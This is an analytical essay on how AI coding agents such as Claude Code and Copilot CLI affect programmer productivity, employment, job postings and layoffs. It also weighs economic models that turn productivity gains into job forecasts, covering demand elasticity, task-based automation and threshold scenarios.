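In January 2026, Microsoft began letting its engineers use Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two newer agents that run in a text window where programmers type commands. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5 and predicted how many pull requests they would have merged without it, based on engineers who never used either. Over the next 16 weeks, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. They already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from earlier tools.

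The adopters weren't a random group. Engineers who submitted at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had submitted none. The odds more than tripled for engineers when over a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used it. To test whether such differences were producing a false effect, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, consistent with the roughly zero effect a sound method should find when there was no rollout. The check can't rule out that adopters happened to start busier projects in January.

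The gain also lasted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers contrast this with an earlier study of open-source projects, in which the gain from Cursor had disappeared by the third month. The researchers who reported the lasting gain work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and acknowledge that this may have shaped their interpretation.

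Comparisons of Copilot and Claude Code show how hard it is to separate a tool's effects from those of its users. At Microsoft, engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. On GitHub, commits rose 199% among Claude Code's adopters and 43% among those who used Copilot's synchronous agent. The products and measures differ, but a forecaster who took either ranking as a fact about the tools would be ignoring who chose them and for what work.

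Microsoft's figure doesn't cover what happens after a pull request is merged. In a survey, engineers described taking on tasks they would previously have skipped, such as splitting a huge test project into five files. This may be worthwhile, but like METR's Cadillac tasks, it adds pull requests without replacing anyone's work.

### Public code and private code

The GitHub study could observe only public projects. Using internal data for November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that their method had identified 24% of the people who used GitHub's asynchronous agent. Those people did 73% of their agent work in public, so the records cover most of that work. The other 76% of users, many of whom are presumably employees working on their companies' products, could be quite different.

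The study of firms, by contrast, covers private work and leaves out hobbyists, but it includes only companies that pay for Jellyfish. Both studies found the largest increase in lines of code, a smaller one in pull requests and a still smaller one in finished software. Because the studies leave out different kinds of work, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Neither a peculiarity of open-source developers nor one of Jira could explain the pattern in both.

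The size of the shrinkage is much less certain. At firms, finished tasks rose by about 38% as much as pull requests in the November data. For synchronous agents on GitHub, releases rose by 31% as much. The two percentages are similar partly by luck, since a Jira task might take an afternoon and a release might contain months of work.

### Whether the bottleneck will last

The records describe tools that have since improved. Among Claude Code's earliest users, the increase in commits held fairly steady through the summer of 2025, then grew sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Demirer and colleagues think better models caused most of this growth, because the increase did not grow similarly among autocomplete users in 2022, whose model stayed the same. Their data end in March 2026, so their figures for lines and commits are probably too low for current agents. Releases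 will have risen as much only if the later stages have also sped up.

Firms also need time to reorganize. Besides moving people from coding to review, they could write better tests or keep changes small.

Agents may also take over code review. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that researchers expect AI to ease the later bottlenecks as it improves. So far it has eased them only to a limited extent. By the November revision, 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and review times had gone up.

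Jellyfish has published a more optimistic account of its own engineers. In *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput*, Ng writes that the doubling persisted nine months later, with 39% fewer requests for changes and 20% fewer bugs per developer. Pull requests were also 82% smaller than those of people who didn't use the tool. Twice as many pull requests, each 82% smaller, would contain almost two-thirds less code in total. Small changes are easier to review, so the team may have improved, but the doubling doesn't mean it did twice as much work. The account covers one team and comes from a company that sells software for measuring such gains.

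Chen and Stratton simulated both possibilities in their revision. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341%, according to Woodruff. The employment estimates come from a period when firms still needed their engineers to check what agents wrote, which looks much more like the first case. A firm that could produce 4.4 times as much with the same engineers would keep all of them only if it had a use for the extra software.

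## Employment, hiring and layoff data

Chen and Stratton's records of about 700 firms showed no significant change in staff numbers after firms adopted agents, but the records didn't separate beginners from experienced engineers. National data cover far more people, and some include workers' ages. In the United States, most of these data show the number of programmers still growing, though more slowly than before 2022. Employment among young people has weakened in the occupations where AI can do the most. Economists disagree about how much of either change AI caused.

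### Young workers on US payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up, and divided them into fifths.

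Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). That 19% includes both the 11% decline and the growth the exposed occupations missed.

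Some people may also count twice in the gap. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57% of the age group's workers in 2022, so for every 100 young workers, exposed occupations lost about six jobs and the others gained about four. A graduate who became a nursing assistant instead of a junior programmer would have lowered employment in the exposed occupations and raised it in the others. Total employment fell by about 2% in the age group but rose in every older group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

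Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement of workers. Across all ages, employment rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 6% in the whole sample. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change among them hardly affects the total.

The decline among young workers came from reduced hiring. The rate at which they left or lost their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay changed little, though the data omit bonuses and stock, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

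The researchers also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, which separate requests to carry out a task from requests for help with learning or improving one's own work. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly asked Claude to carry out tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure. The relationship weakened steadily with age.

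The exposed occupations include bookkeepers, receptionists and customer service workers as well as programmers, and the estimates barely change when computer occupations are excluded, so the results are not mainly about programmers. *Pulling Up the Ladder* (2026), from the developer's newsletter Building in Public, cites the November 2025 version of the payroll study as showing that employment of young software developers fell nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak.

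The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* had a headline figure of 16%, but comparing it with the new 19% is misleading because the older figure came from a model that adjusted for how well individual firms were doing. That model's results proved sensitive to improvements in the researchers' data processing, so they now emphasize the simple gap, which was 15% in July 2025.

ADP's clients aren't typical of all employers, and the sample has few firms with fewer than ten workers. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2 points behind in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The 2-point gap was within the survey's margin of error. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources agreed closely, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. Most of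 the disagreement came from education, health and public administration, so it casts more doubt on the national figure than on the figure for the industries where many programmers work.

### Programmers of all ages

Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) studied programmers as a whole in *AI and Coder Employment*, using the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. They defined coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, including software developers, web developers, database administrators and some scientists. About 5.8 million people were coders when ChatGPT came out.

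Growth in the number of coders fell from about 4.9% a year before then to about 1% a year afterward. In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the workforce, growth fell from about 6% a year to roughly zero.

To check whether coders simply worked in industries that hit hard times, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them as it grew or shrank. If employment at banks grew by 2%, for example, they assumed banks would have 2% more coders. Before ChatGPT's release, actual coder employment fell behind this benchmark by about 1% a year. Afterward, it fell behind by an extra 3% a year.

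A 3% annual reduction over three years would turn 5.8 million jobs into 5.8 × 0.97³, or about 5.3 million, so roughly 500,000 more coding jobs might have existed without the slowdown. Crane and Soto caution that this doesn't mean AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy. Many of the people who would have held those coding jobs found other work, possibly in jobs that now involve some coding.

The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When the researchers made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half lost statistical significance.

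Bessen (2026) reports in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Bessen attributes this growth of about 19% in just over three years to demand for software rising faster than developers' productivity.

Crane and Soto count a group of occupations more than twice as large as the single occupation Bessen counts. Growth of 1% a year in the larger group would have added fewer than 200,000 jobs over the period. If software developers gained 400,000, the other coding occupations must have lost at least 200,000. Some of these losses may be changes in job titles, since Bessen notes that the number of people called "computer programmers" has been falling for decades. The comparison is rough because both figures have sampling errors, but it shows how the number of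 software developers could reach a record while total coding employment nearly stopped growing.

ADP's own count of developers is harder to reconcile with Bessen's. ADP Research reported that the US employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Developers may have moved to firms that ADP covers poorly, such as start-ups. By contrast, *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) found that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021.

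Danish register data, which link workers to their employers, have shown even less effect. According to Crane and Soto, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found little sign that using generative AI had changed workers' pay or employment. Coding agents first came into wide use that year, so the paper provides little evidence about them. A study of people who use AI at work can also miss those who never got a job.

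### Job postings

Job postings respond faster than employment, but they are easy to misread. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that US postings for software developers rose almost 15% after Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, while overall postings fell 7%. Developer postings in June 2026 were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

The same data can look like a recovery or a collapse, depending on the starting date. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low* reports that developer postings more than doubled in 2022, then fell faster than in any other field. By 2025 they were 34% below their 2020 level. FRED, a Federal Reserve database, republishes Indeed's index of these postings as *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026). The index was at 72 on May 1, 2026, with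 February 2020 set at 100. If the peak was above 200, postings have fallen by nearly two-thirds since 2022, and the recent rise has reversed only a small part of that fall.

Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% (some postings were both). In a separate report, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that 69% of developer postings were for senior roles in early 2026, compared with about 14% of postings in all occupations.

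Job postings for beginner developers fell 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped, according to a *Fortune* article that cites the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*). Those four years began near the peak of the hiring boom, so some of the fall would probably have happened without AI.

The recovery may already have weakened. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled, based partly on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies. Job postings also don't always lead to hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

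### How junior jobs can fall while the total grows

The figures measure different groups against different baselines:

| Source | Who or what it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations | Up about 4%, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths | Down about 11% over the same period |
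| Crane and Soto | Coders of all ages | Growth slowed from 4.9% to about 1% a year |
| Bessen | Software developers of all ages | Up over 400,000, to 2.5 million in February 2026 |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Postings for software developers | Up almost 15% from February 2025 |

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 100 of them under 26. If the number of young workers falls by 11% and the number of older ones rises by 5%, total employment rises to 1,034 (89 + 945). A report of record employment in the occupation could therefore be accurate even though there were fewer jobs for recent graduates.

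Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026. Nor did their unemployment rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was similar when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed.

This result is consistent with fewer junior programming jobs if graduates took other work, because someone who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop isn't unemployed. It fits less well with the idea that AI has shut graduates out of the job market altogether. The result covers people with degrees in every subject, so it could also hide losses among computer science graduates.

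### Rival explanations

ChatGPT was released in November 2022. That same year, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, a tax change made software development more expensive, and a hiring boom at technology companies was coming to an end. A chart that shows a change in trend around that time is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by adjusting for occupations' characteristics. The table shows how far young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, at firms the researchers could follow from 2018.

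| Adjusted for | Gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| How often the work can be remote | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, at least by this measure. Construction and similar occupations are sensitive to interest rates but have little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the comparison group more. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure comes from interest rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may not capture the effect of expensive borrowing on software start-ups in 2022.

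Accounting for the share of workers with degrees makes more difference, roughly halving the gap. Perhaps something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, hurt young graduates' prospects. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They treat the figures with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range.

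Overhiring in the pandemic explains some of the decline but probably not all of it. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell 30 points, ending 17 points below where it started. If overhiring had been the only cause, the decline should have stopped in late 2022.

Crane and Soto found that total employment in coder-heavy industries was roughly on its pre-pandemic trend, which fits a correction after overhiring. But coders became a smaller share of the workforce within industries. A general correction would not cause that unless firms had overhired coders in particular, but the number of coders in late 2022 was close to its pre-pandemic trend.

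The tax change is harder to rule out. From 2022, US companies had to deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of immediately. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their result holds when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. That is good evidence that the tax change didn't cause the decline across all exposed jobs, but it cannot show why firms hired fewer young programmers, because the test leaves programmers out. Crane and Soto's evidence is more useful on that question, because they found a similar slowdown among coders in industries that employ few of them, where the tax rules should have mattered less. Studies disagree about whether the change reduced research spending.

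The evidence on offshoring has the same limitation. Young people also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring can't fully explain their losses. But programming is easy to do remotely, and none of these studies counts jobs that moved to other countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations with more remote work available.

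Finally, firms may have hired fewer people because they expected AI to improve. Crane and Soto explain that this would be rational when hiring and firing are expensive. A company that expects to need fewer programmers in two years may avoid hiring someone it would later have to pay to dismiss. Employment then falls before AI has made anyone more productive.

The timing suggests that expectations or causes other than AI played a large part. Coder employment did not clearly fall behind the benchmark until mid-2024, and a statistical test for sudden changes put the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT. For young workers, 15 points of the 19% gap had opened by July 2025. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, only 14% of respondents used coding agents daily. Agents doing programmers' work therefore can't explain most of the decline, although earlier AI tools may have contributed.

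In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their latest results, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say they can't yet tell definitively whether AI is the cause. They still think it may play a meaningful role, because neither interest rates nor remote work would naturally produce a decline that falls mainly on young people in jobs where AI automates tasks. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it doesn't support treating 19%, or 500,000 jobs, as the loss caused by AI.

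### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Layoff announcements can also mislead, even though companies state their reasons and so seem to avoid these statistical problems. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three cases from 2026 that the press linked to AI and found other causes in each.

In February, the payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI was making smaller teams possible and cited improvements in models in late 2025. Later reporting said the company was under financial pressure and had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, reported seeing "very limited gains in productivity" from AI and quit despite being offered a 75% raise.

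Snap, the maker of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, cited AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been pushing the company to cut costs, and Snap had lost money every year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the cuts were in various roles in the augmented reality division. If AI had taken over programming, the cuts should have fallen on programmers throughout the company.

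In May, the financial software company Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts at the same time as deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. News reports linked the cuts to the deals, but Intuit's chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing layers of management and coordination.

AI may contribute to layoffs even at a company in financial trouble. The company may cut staff because it is losing money, then cut more deeply because its managers expect AI to make up for the missing people. Block's and Snap's announcements are consistent with this, but they are poor evidence that agents were already doing the work of the people who left.

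Executives also have a reason to exaggerate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasizing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounded better than financial problems. In the *Harvard Business Review* survey, 39% of executives had made low or moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 21% had made large ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use.

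Narayanan and Kapoor think the tenfold difference shows that executives believe misleading stories about AI. But some executives may have made a reasonable bet, since the tools were still improving when the survey appeared in January 2026. The 2% figure also excludes small cuts made after actual use of AI. It is still the better measure of how much work AI had replaced by then, while the 21% and 39% figures better indicate how many people had lost jobs because of forecasts.

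### Why companies might hide AI's role

In March 2025 New York became the first state to add a question about AI to the notices that companies must file before mass layoffs. In the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box for AI. By late May 2026 only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it. Its notice covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the state over the period, or about 0.2%.

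Narayanan and Kapoor say that the figure holds only if the filings are accurate. A company has several possible reasons to leave the box blank. Ticking it could attract attention from journalists, angry customers and politicians who want to tax or regulate automation. Employees who read that AI replaced their colleagues may be less willing to help install more of it. A chief executive can speak loosely when boasting about AI to investors, but a lawyer filling in an official form will probably prefer "restructuring" if that is also true.

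Employers can often leave AI out of an honest explanation for layoffs. If AI lets a company merge two teams and dismiss 30 people, managers could honestly attribute the layoffs to either the software or the merger. AI can also affect a firm through its competitors. A web design agency that loses clients to cheaper rivals that use agents would truthfully report that it cut staff because sales fell.

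The form also doesn't cover jobs that disappear without a layoff. If 10% of a company's programmers leave each year and it doesn't replace them, it will have 27% fewer after three years without having to file a notice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to prefer slower hiring, because dismissing people costs money and loses the knowledge that makes AI useful. The payroll data support this for young workers. Layoffs may still have played some part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed occupations.

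Companies therefore have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in public and to play it down in official filings. Neither the announcements nor the form gives a reliable count, and the true figure could be higher than 0.2%.

### Why employment data arrive late

Employment data are the most direct evidence of whether AI is replacing programmers because they count people with jobs. A forecaster who uses them doesn't have to guess how a test score or a faster programmer will affect the number of people a company employs. However, employment data take longer than other kinds of evidence to show a change.

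Collecting and publishing the data causes part of the delay. The payroll study is unusually quick. Its figures for June 2026 appeared in August, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* is set up to provide monthly updates. But the Census Bureau survey that the researchers used as a check only had data up to 2024. The household survey that Crane and Soto used comes out monthly, but its samples are too small to follow narrow groups such as programmers in their early twenties, and it has no data for October 2025.

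Employment also changes slowly. Suppose that 100,000 people work in an occupation and 10,000 leave each year, and that employers have been replacing all of them. If AI leads employers to hire a fifth fewer people, 8,000 will join in the first year and employment will fall by only 2%, which a survey could easily miss. Among workers aged 22 to 25, about a quarter turn 26 each year. If every new hire were 22, the same cut in hiring would shrink the group by about 5% in a year. Researchers therefore look for the first signs of a change among young workers, but for the same reason a decline among them can look alarming before total employment has changed noticeably.

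Employment data lag behind the rapid improvement and spread of agents. The share of new GitHub pull requests drafted by agents more than doubled between March and September 2026, so payroll records that end in June miss much of the increase. A company that first gave its programmers a capable agent in September might not revise its hiring plans until the next annual budget. The effect on its staff would then appear in 2027, and national statistics would show it later still.

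## Economic models that turn productivity gains into job forecasts

Employment data arrive late, so anyone who forecasts how agents will affect jobs needs a model of how employers and customers will respond, even if that model is only an unstated assumption. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, who had earlier warned of a white-collar bloodbath, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans, 2026) replies that this is only one possibility. Lawyers whose work is 90% automated might serve more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

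### How demand turns a speedup into more or fewer jobs

The number of workers an industry needs is its output divided by the output of each worker. Suppose agents double what each programmer produces, and competition then halves the price of software. How much more software customers buy depends on the elasticity of demand, *ε*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If *ε* is constant, halving the price multiplies purchases by 2^*ε*. Each programmer now produces twice as much, so employment is multiplied by

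2^*ε* / 2 = 2^(*ε*−1)

If output per worker doubled and the price halved, an industry with 1,000 programmers would need about 710 at a demand elasticity of 0.5, 1,000 at 1, and about 1,410 at 1.5. Larger productivity gains widen these differences. If output per worker rose tenfold and the price fell by 90%, the industry would need about 320 programmers at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3,160 at 1.5.

The formula assumes that the price of software falls in proportion to the labor needed to produce it, but programmers' pay is only part of the cost. If pay makes up half the cost and the rest goes to sales, servers and other expenses, doubling output per programmer cuts the price by only 25%. At an elasticity of 1.5, purchases would then rise by 54% and employment would fall by 23%. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2.4. Fees for AI and higher profits also limit the fall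 in price, so an elasticity slightly above 1 is not enough to protect jobs.

Bessen's figures suggest that demand for software is elastic, but they don't measure *ε* directly. US software output, adjusted for price changes, has grown by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer rose 150% from 2003 to 2025, or about 4.3% a year. If prices fell in line with productivity and nothing else affected demand, *ε* would be about 2.1. But customers also bought more software because they grew richer and acquired smartphones. If half of the growth would have happened without a fall in prices, *ε* would be about 1.1.

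Bessen finds that productivity growth sped up after 2022, from 3.9% to 6.0% a year, while the number of developers kept rising, and doubts that a further 50% improvement in productivity would reverse that rise. But demand can become less responsive to price. In the 19th century, machines took over most of the labor of making cloth, yet textile employment grew for decades because lower prices attracted so many new buyers. By the mid-20th century, people had enough clothes, and lower prices no longer led them to buy much more. Bessen accepts that demand for software could reach the same point, or that jobs could disappear because producing software no longer requires human labor.

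The productivity figure in the formula has to be the gain for the whole job, not the speedup in coding. Cunningham calculates that if AI makes someone five times as fast at tasks that take 10% of their time, their total output could rise by anywhere from 8.7% to 400%, depending on how easily those tasks can replace the rest. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, which puts software development close to the lower figure.

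### Displaced tasks and new ones

Economists often study automation with a task-based model developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In this model, production requires many tasks, and firms assign each one to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation widens the range of tasks that machines can do. Restrepo (2023) explains in *Automation* that this takes work away from people but also lowers costs. Gans describes a third effect in the model, which is that innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

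Suppose agents take over 40% of the work of 100 employees. The firm would need 60 people for the remaining work. If lower costs led customers to buy 25% more, it would need 75. If new tasks, such as testing agents before use, required another ten people, it would need 85. If sales rose by 60% instead of 25%, it would need 106, including those ten. A measure of AI exposure is meant to estimate only the 40%, so it can't distinguish between these outcomes.

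The example also assumes that automating one task doesn't affect how well people do the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) drop that assumption in *O-Ring Automation*. They build on economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* (Imas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*). One bad part can ruin the whole product, so the model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together. Workers have a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, they can spend longer on the rest.

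Suppose a programmer has 40 hours for four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the number of hours spent on it. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 10, the same as the programmer achieves in 10 hours.

| Tasks done by the machine | Programmer's hours per remaining task | Value of the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10,000 |
| One | 13.3 | 23,700 |
| Two | 20 | 40,000 |
| Three | 40 | 40,000 |
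| All four | None | 10,000 |

The product becomes four times as valuable, even though the machine is no better than the programmer was, because the programmer can now spend all 40 hours on the one remaining task. Replacing the programmer on that task too would undo the gain unless the machine became four times as good at it. The firm might still accept a worse product to save a salary.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures overstate how many people AI will displace when tasks depend on one another in this way, and that workers' income can rise when AI automates part of a job. They also find that firms may automate several tasks at once, because automating one changes the benefit of automating the others. Adoption can therefore jump even if the technology improves smoothly.

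Higher value per worker doesn't guarantee more jobs. If customers wanted no more than before, one programmer in the example could replace four. Firms may also divide the remaining work differently. Gans expects job boundaries in software to shift quickly as companies separate overseeing AI from dealing with clients and from technical work. A study that assumes the old division of work could miss much of the effect on programmers' jobs.

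### Whether AI removes the expert or the routine part

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that it matters which tasks disappear, as well as how many. In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. When machines take over the easier tasks, the job becomes more demanding, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. When they take over the hardest tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

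Computers took over routine work from two kinds of clerk in the United States between 1980 and 2018, with opposite results:

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their most skilled work, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. The same pattern appeared across 303 occupations. In MIT Sloan's account of the research, Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example. Satellite navigation made their knowledge of local streets unnecessary, which led to lower pay and many more drivers.

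These results concern the kind of task that machines remove. The number of tasks removed had a separate effect, and occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, therefore criticize debates that focus only on which jobs AI will eliminate.

Writing code could be the easier part of a job or the expert part, depending on whose job it is. For a senior engineer, it may be easier than design and review. The model would then predict fewer, better-paid engineers, which fits the fall in postings for beginners and the rise in senior pay. For an accountant who wants a small program, writing code was the expert task, and agents remove that barrier. Many more people could then produce software, probably for less pay than programmers used to earn.

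The model assumes that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's work is above 1. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have declined because the remaining clerks became so productive that employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. A forecaster who applies the model to programmers therefore still needs an estimate of demand. The model also assumes that people continue to do whatever machines can't, so it doesn't describe a job that machines can do entirely.

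### The case that people will remain necessary

Narayanan and Kapoor think software development will not become such a job, because however good the models get, people will still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. They consider software a demanding test of this claim, since adoption has been very fast and few regulations limit it. If mass layoffs haven't happened in software, they expect most other professions to be even better protected.

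Accountability is probably their best argument, because it doesn't depend on how skilled the agents are. A bank whose software loses customers' records wants a person or company it can question, sue or stop paying, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes doesn't provide one. Deciding what to build also depends partly on what people want. An agent could predict whether a firm would prefer a fast program or a cheap one, but the firm still bears the consequences of the choice.

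Even if firms need a person to answer for code, that doesn't determine how many people they need. Chief executives already answer for code they have never read, and one engineer might be able to answer for the work of a hundred agents. Customers could also tell an agent what they want without going through a programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on layoffs comes from a period when agents were still bad at deciding and checking, so it can't show whether firms would keep people for those stages once agents did them well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that some engineers may have unstable careers while overall demand stays strong.

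### The case for a threshold

Others expect the bottlenecks to protect workers only until agents can do every stage. The demand formula shows why this might happen without warning. If AI does half of the work on each program at no cost, output per worker doubles, and if it does 90%, output rises tenfold. The table starts from 1,000 programmers and assumes, as before, that prices fall in line with productivity gains.

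| Share of the work done by AI | Jobs if *ε* = 0.5 | Jobs if *ε* = 1 | Jobs if *ε* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 710 | 1,000 | 1,410 |
| 90% | 320 | 1,000 | 3,160 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers, although no real market would keep growing at a constant elasticity until it employed ten times as many people. When demand is inelastic, employment falls gradually, which is visible in the figures, but when demand is elastic, it grows until AI takes over the last part of the work and then falls suddenly. A record number of developers is therefore good evidence against a gradual decline but weak evidence against a sudden one later.

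Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a similar pattern in wages across the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. In their model people can do all tasks, while machines, which they call capital, can do only a share Φ of them. With one unit of labor, *K* units of capital and technology held constant, output and the wage are

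*Y* = [*K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) × Φ^(1/*σ*) + (1 − Φ)^(1/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*w* = [*Y* × (1 − Φ)]^(1/*σ*)

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In one of their examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labor and tasks are poor substitutes for one another (*σ* = 0.2). The formulas then give these wages, relative to an economy with no automation:

| Share of tasks automated | Wage |
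|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 85% | 6.0 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because only people can do the remaining tasks, and the economy needs those tasks done to use its abundant capital fully. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Eventually labor is no longer scarce, and from about 91% automation onward, an hour of work is worth no more than the same amount of capital. Wages fall by about 85% from their peak. An economist with data only up to 80% automation would have seen wages growing faster and faster.

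This example holds capital fixed. If investment keeps up with automation, the fall in wages can come later, and if enough tasks are too complex to automate, wages may rise forever. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse after a burst of automation but recover once investment catches up. They also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people will keep the tasks of making decisions about software and being accountable for it.

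*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the strongest version of the threshold argument for a single profession, because it models workers with different skills separately. While AI can do only some of the tasks that use a skill, workers with that skill can move to the others. Their pay includes a premium because nobody else can do that work. Once AI can do the last of these tasks, the premium disappears and their pay drops immediately to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Programmers could therefore be especially well paid shortly before their pay drops.

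The drop is sudden only if firms have plenty of computing power and are waiting for AI to learn the task. If AI can already do the task but computing power is too scarce to use it everywhere, workers move gradually and their pay changes smoothly. Restrepo also finds that workers' total pay ends up higher than before AGI, though some skills lose value and labor's share of national income shrinks toward zero.

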